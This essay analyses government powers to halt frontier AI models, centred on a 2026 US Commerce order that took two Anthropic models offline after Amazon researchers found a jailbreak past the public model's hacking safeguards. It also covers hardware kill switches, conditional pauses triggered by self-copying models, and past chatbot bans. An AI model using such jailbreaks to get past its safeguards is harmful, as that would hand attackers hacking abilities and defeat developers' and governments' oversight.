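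This argument is persuasive for information, because a government that knows which developer has the dangerous model can stop that developer and leave the others alone. It is less persuasive for powers and staff in general. Most of Winter and Bullock's own historical examples are of governments that regulated too much or too early. The personal computer made a 1992 American law on home taping out of date almost at once. Strict nuclear regulation, they write, arguably kept cheap clean power off the market, and hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. Nuclear regulators were strict even though they had plenty of engineers and legal authority.

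### A switch that nobody presses

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, supports a global power to stop AI even though he distrusts central control. In *d/acc* (2025) he defends speeding up defensive technologies, such as better air filtering and more secure software, without giving central authorities more power. But he found one criticism from AI safety researchers compelling: if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there won't be time to build the defences.

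He would start with legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

He suggests fitting industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so nobody could authorize one device without authorizing them all. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and he expects the nuisance of a weekly connection to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

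Buterin argues that having this ability would do little harm to developers until it was used. That is probably true of their daily work, since the chips would run as usual, though he does not estimate the harm. His argument leaves out the risk of an accidental shutdown. The hardware stops unless all three bodies sign, so a cyberattack on one of them, or a dispute over its budget, could halt most of the world's AI without anyone deciding that AI was dangerous.

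Such a blunt switch, however, is hard to justify using against ordinary dangers. If stopping nearly all industrial AI did damage of 100 instead of 10, the threshold for acting against an ordinary danger, with M at 100, would be 51%. For a catastrophe ten times as bad, it would be 9%. The signers would have good reason to ignore a troubling test result from a single company, but to act if they believed that superintelligent AI was about to escape human control. This suits Buterin's purpose, but it leaves governments without a remedy for smaller dangers.

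Buterin calls both liability and the hardware pause temporary stopgaps. He estimates that within about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer can do today. Such a halt only gives people more time, and he wants them to use it to work on defences.

### Waiting for a trigger

Some AI safety researchers favour a conditional pause, a rule that governments adopt now but that stops development only if a model crosses a set line. The line might be that the model can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. The developer could resume work after showing that the danger won't materialise. An immediate pause would instead stop everyone from training anything more capable than today's models.

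Proponents of the conditional version argue that waiting provides better evidence. Safety researchers learn more from models that are closer to the dangerous ones, and testing a finished model is more informative than guessing its abilities from the compute used to train it. Proponents also argue that clear signs of danger would make the public more willing to accept a long pause. A pause that started now might lapse before it was most needed, and if nothing bad had happened by then, people might not trust the next warning. They add that the conditional rule is easier to support, because someone who thinks the danger is remote loses nothing by agreeing to it, and no company has to stop what it is already doing.

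People who want a pause now also argue that countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, so a pause will come too late if they start only when a model crosses the line. This is a good reason to start negotiating early, but governments could also negotiate a conditional treaty early. A harder problem for a conditional treaty is that the tests might miss the danger, or a company might learn to keep its scores just below the line. An immediate pause doesn't need these tests, but it does need a limit on training that officials can measure.

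A conditional pause also depends on the government being ready to enforce it. If a government needs a year to enforce the rule after a model crosses the line, it has to set the line low enough to give a year's warning, and so must again decide on weak evidence.

### A developer stops waiting

Anthropic's own policy history is one example of waiting for evidence. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, explains why Anthropic had previously asked governments for little more than transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. He had seen this happen with the company's voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some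 of the biggest risks are not on the list. A law is also much harder to revise than a company's own policy.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, changed his mind. He says it showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he now thinks governments should regulate them much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit models above a compute threshold to outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release or reverse it. He would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against favouritism.

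Like other proponents, Amodei worries about how long governments take to act. Congress can take several years, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in that time. He thinks the government's recent steps are at least a year behind the technology. He also expects that AI may later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He wants governments to lay the foundations for rules to address that possibility, without imposing them yet, so that they can respond faster when new dangers appear. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the essay, lists infrastructure for containing or shutting down systems outside their developers' control as a promising direction, but says this work is less developed than the work on cyber risks.

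Winter and Bullock had argued two months earlier that governments should concentrate on keeping their options open, while accepting that preparation might one day not be enough. Amodei thinks it no longer is. His account only partly supports the idea that people wait until they know more, because he also says that the milder policies had felt like all that was possible. An outsider also couldn't check whether the risks have become "more definite", which is his condition for moving beyond transparency. He has a commercial interest too, since an established company can afford outside testing more easily than a newcomer, though the power would also apply to his own models.

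If officials in the worked example could block releases, they wouldn't have to leave a model in use for a year while they gathered evidence, because the testing would come first. If H is 10 for a year without a harmless model, it is less than 1 for a month's delay. Waiting would also protect against dangers that arise when outsiders use the model, but not if the model escapes during testing or somebody steals the weights. Officials would also have to decide about every model above the threshold, whether or not anyone had raised an alarm.

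### Would officials wait?

The lead-time argument shows that a prepared government has time to wait, but the model suggests several reasons why it might not.

An official may have a private motive to halt AI. Suppose she gains b from ordering a halt, whether this year or next. Her expected loss is 10.5 − b if she halts today and 4.2 − 0.2b if she waits, because by next year she will probably have no reason to halt. She halts today if b is more than about 7.9, so being able to wait does not restrain an official who wants a halt strongly enough for its own sake.

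Fear of blame can have a similar effect on an honest official, and that fear is greater when she has a power and doesn't use it. Suppose it again adds 50 to the cost of a missed halt. She still waits if she is sure that nothing will go wrong during the year, but the risk of early damage that she will tolerate falls from 54% to 27%.

Officials also have a reason to act early, even on weak evidence, if their power to stop AI is getting weaker. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights next month, a halt is useless after that. Officials might also expect to lose the power through a court case or an election. Buterin's estimate about laptops implies that a limit on large computers will become less effective over time. MIRI similarly argues that controls on chips are promising now because few companies can make them, but would become much less promising if the supply chain expanded. MIRI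 would not necessarily favor waiting anyway, because a catastrophe may come without warning.

An official is more likely to wait if she has said in advance which test result would make her act, because that gives her a defence when people ask why she hasn't acted. She also needs a date for the next test and good reason to believe she will still be able to stop the model then.

Her patience matters more if alarms are frequent. Suppose there are ten alarms over several years, each like the one in the example. A prepared government that halted at once each time would stop eight or nine harmless models. If it waited for the evidence each time, it would on average stop fewer than one harmless model, but it would have about a 26% chance of missing at least one dangerous model.

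## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models show?

In the worked example, a prepared government could halt a model in a day. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide in less than five hours. It used a kind of export-control letter that it had used before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. It withdrew the order eighteen days later.

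### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted organisations that use it for defence. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and much of its protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5.

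The launch did not surprise the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the government among the testers who had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic notified officials several times and that they did not object.

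Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct what followed in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Press accounts summarised by iClarified (2026) report that security researchers then tested Amazon's findings and President Trump approved the action.

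The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further explanation. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., nobody could use either model.

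In a letter obtained by Bloomberg and described in the News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. He gave no reasons and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Commerce had not asked for a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check their nationality.

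### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a copy of the letter quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The partners were a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline, presumably because anyone could sign up for it.

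Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also makes the model refuse harmless programming requests more often.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who covered the withdrawal for Reuters, saw Lutnick's letter. They wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and fix security risks in the two models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

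In its own announcement, Anthropic goes further. It promises the government early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promises computing power for the government evaluators' research and staff to work beside them. Anthropic describes these commitments partly as new proposals and partly as a continuation of earlier work, so it is hard to say how many the government demanded.

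Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary framework under which developers could offer frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. After the order, Anthropic was committed to cooperating on future models and faced a penalty if it did not. The government kept much of the leverage it had gained even after the halt ended.

### Is using a model an export?

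An "is informed" letter is a confidential notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a regulation. Imposing it takes very little work, because officials need only draft a letter and get it signed.

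BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from a short list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. That is an odd basis for an order that also covered civilians in countries such as Norway, and Lutnick didn't say which military-intelligence use he feared. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

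Even if both provisions cover the models, Anthropic probably was not exporting anything. When someone in Oslo uses Fable, questions and answers cross the internet, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. For foreigners inside the United States, the government relies on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

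There are two ways to defend the order. The first is that it guards against distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this, so it cannot easily deny the danger. However, the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though skilled engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code, and distillation looks similar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises the second defence, which is that a model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for, say, cyberattack software. That might justify controlling certain answers, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole.

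Other officials and legislators had acted as if the power did not exist. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not cover remote access. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025.

Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, who wrote *Radical Optionality* with Winter, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court had little time to test its legal basis.

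Anthropic thought the order was wrong but complied within hours, so doubts about the order's legal basis did not delay its effect. The company risked criminal penalties and had filed for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier, which gave it strong reasons not to defy the government while a court decided what "release" meant. A weak legal basis deters officials from using a power only if they expect someone to challenge it before they get what they want.

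### What Amazon's researchers had found

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who still advised the president, published the fullest version of the government's case on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had got past the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, officials then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic patched the flaw. He also accused the company of inconsistency, since it had lobbied for the government to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon.

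Sacks based his account on conversations. But according to IAPP, a senior White House official also told Politico that export controls were a "last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. By its account, the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps.

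Anthropic published test results on 30 June in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in Amazon's report. The company also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

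This is good evidence about the technique in the report, but it comes from the company with the most to gain. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, offers some support. She read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The center belongs to the department that issued the order, so its agreement would be awkward for the department, but the claim reached the public through Anthropic.

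The government may have known more than it disclosed. Semafor, citing a single source, reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. If the group did have access, the danger was much greater than that posed by a few minor bugs. Semafor could not determine what evidence the government had, and Anthropic says officials never raised the suspected access in their talks about the jailbreak.

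Part of the disagreement is about which standard to apply, and would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, under which officials consider what a model adds to what attackers can already do, from a capability-based approach, under which a model's having a sensitive ability is enough to justify restricting it. Anthropic was arguing from incremental risk. There is a serious argument for the capability-based approach, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and officials who wait to prove that it is new may act too late. This approach is also much easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

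The simple decision model favours the incremental approach, because it counts only the damage a halt prevents. If stopping Fable prevented only a tenth of the damage, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the prepared official's threshold would be 60% instead of 11%. If it prevented none, no probability of danger would justify the halt. The government could reply that the first jailbreak is a sign of worse ones, and that the next might expose abilities no other public model has.

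On the published evidence, the order was probably a wrongful halt. The safeguards did have a flaw, but weaker models already exposed the public to the danger that Amazon's researchers demonstrated.

### Evidence of motive

Officials in the same administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. In February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei a few days to allow the military unrestricted use of its Claude models. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would otherwise either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt the model. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as too risky to use and the second as too important to do without. Anthropic would not give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous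 weapons. Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would exclude the company, and on 3 March Hegseth issued the formal supply chain risk finding, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two lawsuits and won one. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Rita Lin wrote that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

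On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the second statute, 2–1. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that building restrictions into Claude was enough, whatever the motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the court also found no causal link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of such advocacy and had broken off over a contract term. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the decision before completing the required review, which they called "the hallmark of pretext." The government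 opposed a rehearing on 18 November, and the request was still pending on 20 November.

Neither court ruled on the June order, which came from a different department under a different law. The designation makes it easier to believe that ill will played a part in June, but it also shows how hard that is to prove. The two courts had formal written findings to consider and still disagreed about whether the designation was a punishment, while Lutnick's letter contained no findings.

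The day after the order, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever" three months earlier, and that every passing day proved it right. At least one cabinet member was therefore pleased with the order, but that doesn't show he influenced it. The officials Politico named in its account of Friday's calls were Bessent, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

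The government's treatment of other companies is stronger evidence that it singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. If the danger was what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, the government should have worried about GPT-5.5 as well. An official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos, and that any model that did would also have to go through the administration. That answer makes sense if the danger was everything Fable's safeguards were meant to block. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which makes it less convincing that Anthropic was singled out, though the administration had threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

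Some of the distrust came from a disagreement over access to Mythos rather than from contracts or speech. In the spring the government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an occasion to take a step that some of them already wanted, though their reason may still have been security.

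There is little sign that anyone was protecting a competitor. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the order. The other companies that called officials remain unnamed, so their interests are unknown.

The quick reversal fits more than one motive. A government that wanted to destroy the company would hardly have let it back after eighteen days, and Sacks had said from the start that the problem should be easy to solve. As Axios observed in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), the order was also embarrassing for an administration that runs a programme to sell American AI abroad. But if officials believed on 12 June that a jailbroken Fable was a weapon, it is strange that a better filter against one technique satisfied them while Anthropic was still saying that perfect protection was probably impossible. People familiar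 with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei's hands-off role had reduced friction, so the dispute was at least partly personal.

According to Steptoe, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Judging by the public record, both probably played a part. That would mean the order was motivated partly by hostility to Anthropic, though this is unproven.

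### Two readings

Critics of readiness can read the case as confirming their prediction. Commerce could use its power by sending one letter, and it did so about a day after a phone call, on evidence it did not publish. That ease explains the 90-minute deadline, the missing reasons and the choice of a company that powerful officials already disliked. If officials had needed a new regulation or a judge's permission, they would have had to describe the danger in writing, and someone would probably have asked whether GPT-5.5 could do the same.

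But nobody had built the power for AI, and it was a poor fit, so it was not ready in the sense that advocates of preparation mean. Officials also say they tried persuasion first, which they would not have needed to do if they had only wanted a pretext. The critics give little weight to the National Security Agency's earlier alarm, which suggests that a more demanding procedure might have delayed the order without preventing it.

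Supporters of readiness can answer that the government improvised because it had not prepared. Just Security suggests that without broader rules for AI, Commerce may have had no option except private, one-off directives. Hoefer adds that the government could already test frontier models but had published no standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. A purpose-built power could have suspended the public version for everyone, or only its programming features, and let the defenders in Project Glasswing keep their tool. The power that Commerce used could only distinguish people by nationality, so it did more damage than the danger justified, at least to Americans. This reading also explains why the two sides spent the following weeks working on rules for future cases. Only days before the order, Amodei had asked for a power to block releases with protections against favouritism,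 which the power used against Anthropic lacked.

The lack of a proper process doesn't explain the secrecy or the haste. No statute stopped Lutnick from telling Anthropic what he was afraid of, and the government had seen Fable before its launch and hadn't objected. A proper process would have given officials better options, but the same officials would still have made the decision.

Of the four parts of ready enforcement capacity, the government had some information, a plausible legal authority and a company that would switch off its own models on demand. It lacked the fourth, settled rules on who decides, on what evidence, and when a halt ends. Those rules would have slowed a bad order down, and *Radical Optionality* and similar proposals could supply them without giving anyone a new power to stop a model. So the case is evidence against leaving a government with strong powers and no procedure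 for using them.

One case can't show whether powers that are easy to use generally lead to early halts. The order is famous because officials acted, and nobody outside the government knows how many alarming reports they received and set aside. Nobody can know what would have happened if the letter had been unavailable, either. Commerce might have left Fable alone, or Congress might have passed something harsher after a real attack.

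## How often do governments use stopping powers they already hold?

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, signed an order that cut off Italian users' access to ChatGPT. He used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The article was not designed for AI, but it lets every national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. An internal rule lets the Garante's president act without his board in urgent cases. The board ratified the order nine days later, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

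Ten days before the order, a leak exposed users' conversations and payment details, as the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. Garante Privacy (2024) adds that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age check, though OpenAI meant it for users over 13. Of these problems, only the leak was sudden. Carlo Blengino, in a message quoted by Benedetto (2023), complained that the order never explained why the matter was too urgent for the board to meet.

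The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to respond, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal database of the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for OpenAI to meet by the end of the month, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. As with the Fable 5 order three years later, one signature was enough to issue the order, and the company itself blocked access. But the Garante published its reasons, and OpenAI knew within two weeks what would end the ban.

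### What the Italian ban cost

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) treated the ban as a natural experiment. They compared software developers in Italy with developers in nearby countries, using public records of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered.

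That figure comes from a single measure, the chance that a developer published a finished version of some software on a given day. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance was normally about 2.4%, and the ban cut it by 1.2 percentage points. Neither their total activity nor the amount of code they contributed changed significantly. The ban had no detectable effect on developers who listed no organisation.

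Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which uses data on over 36,000 users. They found that losing ChatGPT had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers did better without it and were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two business days, perhaps because the chatbot of early 2023 gave them faulty code and they were slow to spot the errors.

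Effects this small are hard to measure because developers' output varies so much. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same ban, follows developers in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks. The Italians averaged 5.33 code contributions a week, with a standard deviation of 16.59.

Kreitmeir and Raschky don't estimate H, the damage from a wrongful halt, in either of their papers. Public code is a small part of what Italians used ChatGPT for, and the ban was easy to get around. GitHub's coding assistant still worked, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard, and Italians searched more for software that hides a user's location. Such workarounds reduce both the damage a halt does and the protection it gives. People use AI for much more of their work now, so the same four-week ban would probably do more damage today.

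### DeepSeek and Grok

Regulators used similar powers against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025. In January 2026 several governments blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after users used it to make sexual images of real women and children.

| Order | Power used | Time taken | Stated reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, March 2023 | GDPR | 10 days after the leak | Leak, unlawful data collection, no age check | Lifted after four weeks, when OpenAI made changes |
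| DeepSeek, Italy, January 2025 | GDPR | 2 days after the Garante questioned the company | The company claimed EU law did not apply to it | No end date |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, February 2025 | Privacy regulator's recommendation, which DeepSeek accepted | About two weeks after the first questions | Handling of personal data | New downloads resumed after ten weeks |
| Grok, Indonesia, January 2026 | Ministry's rules for online services | About two weeks after the images began to spread | Sexual images made without consent | Conditional return after three weeks |
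| Grok, Malaysia, January 2026 | Communications law | 8 days after the first notice to X | The same, and X's inadequate replies | Lifted after twelve days, when X added safeguards |

These halts were imposed quickly, but most were short. Four of the five ended within three months, each after the company agreed to change something. The exception is Italy's order against DeepSeek, which had denied that the Garante had any authority over it. These cases give little support to the fear that halts never end, at least where a company can find out what the regulator wants and is willing to do it.

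None of the orders concerned the dangers that advocates of readiness worry about most. Officials were responding to harm that had already happened or to a breach of privacy law, so they did not have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was. The orders therefore show little about how much evidence officials would demand before stopping a model that might help someone build a weapon.

### The times nothing happened

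Newspapers report the orders that regulators issue, but they rarely report that an official read an alarming file and decided not to act. A collection of cases in which officials used a stopping power therefore can't show how often they use it. Calculating that rate also requires counting the occasions on which they could have used it.

The rate at which governments use a power doesn't show by itself whether having the power leads to more halts. Suppose officials with a ready power receive 100 alarming reports and stop five models. If officials without it would have stopped three of those models by stretching an older law, the power caused only two of the five halts. To estimate this effect, we would need to compare governments with and without the power that face similar dangers.

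In March 2023, people in all 27 EU countries could use ChatGPT, and authorities in all of them held the same GDPR power to stop it, but only Italy's did. Holding the power was not enough to make a regulator use it. However, one in 27 understates the regulators' willingness to act, since some may have been waiting to see what Italy achieved, and in April they set up a joint task force.

The orders that Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has issued against chatbots seem to owe more to the Garante itself than to the regulation it enforces. It stopped Replika, a companion chatbot, two months before it stopped ChatGPT, and within two days of questioning DeepSeek, it ordered the company to stop. Berlin's data-protection commissioner, who works under the same regulation, acted against DeepSeek only in June 2025, when she reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful content. The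 Garante may be stricter than other regulators. Or orders may be easier to issue in Italy because the Garante's president can act alone, which is what critics of readiness would expect. These cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The response to Grok is ambiguous in the same way. Indonesia's communications ministry, which routinely blocks websites, blocked Grok. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation and would have needed a court's approval to block the service. The country that could block Grok more easily did so, which fits the critics' prediction. But Indonesia and Malaysia also ban pornography altogether, so their officials had more reason to act as well as an easier way to do it.

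The count of uses is also incomplete. Outsiders learn of an "is informed" letter only if someone discloses it. South Korea's regulator got what it wanted with a recommendation rather than an order. If a minister persuades a company by phone to withdraw a model, there is no order to count, even though the company may have agreed because the minister could have required it.

### A new power in Brussels and an old one in Texas

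Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes every frontier model. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet.

Four months without a restriction is weak evidence that the Commission is restrained. A regulator that restricts one model a year on average has about a 72% chance of restricting none in its first four months, and even one that restricts nine a year has a 5% chance. The procedure also takes time, because the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission asks the developer to act. Critics who expect hasty halts from powers that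 are easy to use would therefore expect few from this one.

Officials can also slow AI with powers unrelated to AI. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, for reasons other than AI safety. Control of the grid is one of the cruder technical means of stopping AI, but the pause affected only sites that still needed approval.

The Texas pause shows that a government can hold back AI development without any AI law. It would be unfair to call the pause an abuse, because it did not order anyone to stop a model, and grid operators are supposed to worry about large new users. Voters can also hold back AI development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Americans passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the midterm elections. Neither the pause nor the measures can show whether having a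 power makes officials or voters more likely to use it, because nobody has counted how often the same people let a project through.

They do pose a problem for critics, because if governments decline to create a purpose-built power, officials may just use a worse tool. Supporters of readiness can say this happened in June.

### Emergencies that are cheap to declare

Constitutions offer a better comparison, because many countries have emergency powers and the rules for invoking them differ. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who study the economics of constitutions, measure how easily a government can declare a state of emergency. Their index runs from 0 to 1, and a country scores higher if the executive can declare an emergency without the legislature's consent and if the constitution lists many grounds for doing so. A second index measures the powers the government gains, such as the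 power to censor the media, suspend rights or dissolve parliament.

*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) covers 1985 to 2014, when at least 137 countries declared an emergency. Where declaring one was easier, governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters but not more over political turmoil.

This is the most direct evidence that making emergency powers easier to activate leads governments to use them more, but the political uses that critics worry about most did not increase. The screening argument suggests a reason, since a difficult procedure stops only officials who have little to gain. A government that thinks it may lose power in a riot has so much to gain from declaring an emergency that the procedure hardly matters. Ease of activation matters more when the government has less to gain, as it may after a moderate flood.

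Governments may still declare disasters for self-serving reasons, though. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that the easier it is to declare an emergency after a disaster, the more basic rights suffer. They also found that more people die in disasters of similar severity when the constitution gives the executive more emergency powers. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. An alarming test result from an AI model may be more like a flood than a riot, because it gives officials a respectable reason to act when their political survival is not at stake.

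The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a cleaner test, because nearly every government faced the same danger within a few months. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021, *This time is different?*) followed 158 countries day by day in early 2020. By 10 May, 99 governments had declared an emergency. Governments that would gain more powers from a declaration were significantly more likely to make one, but the ease of declaring had no significant effect. Their coefficients imply that the odds of a declaration on any given day were about 2.3 times as high when a constitution scored 0.1 higher on the index of powers.

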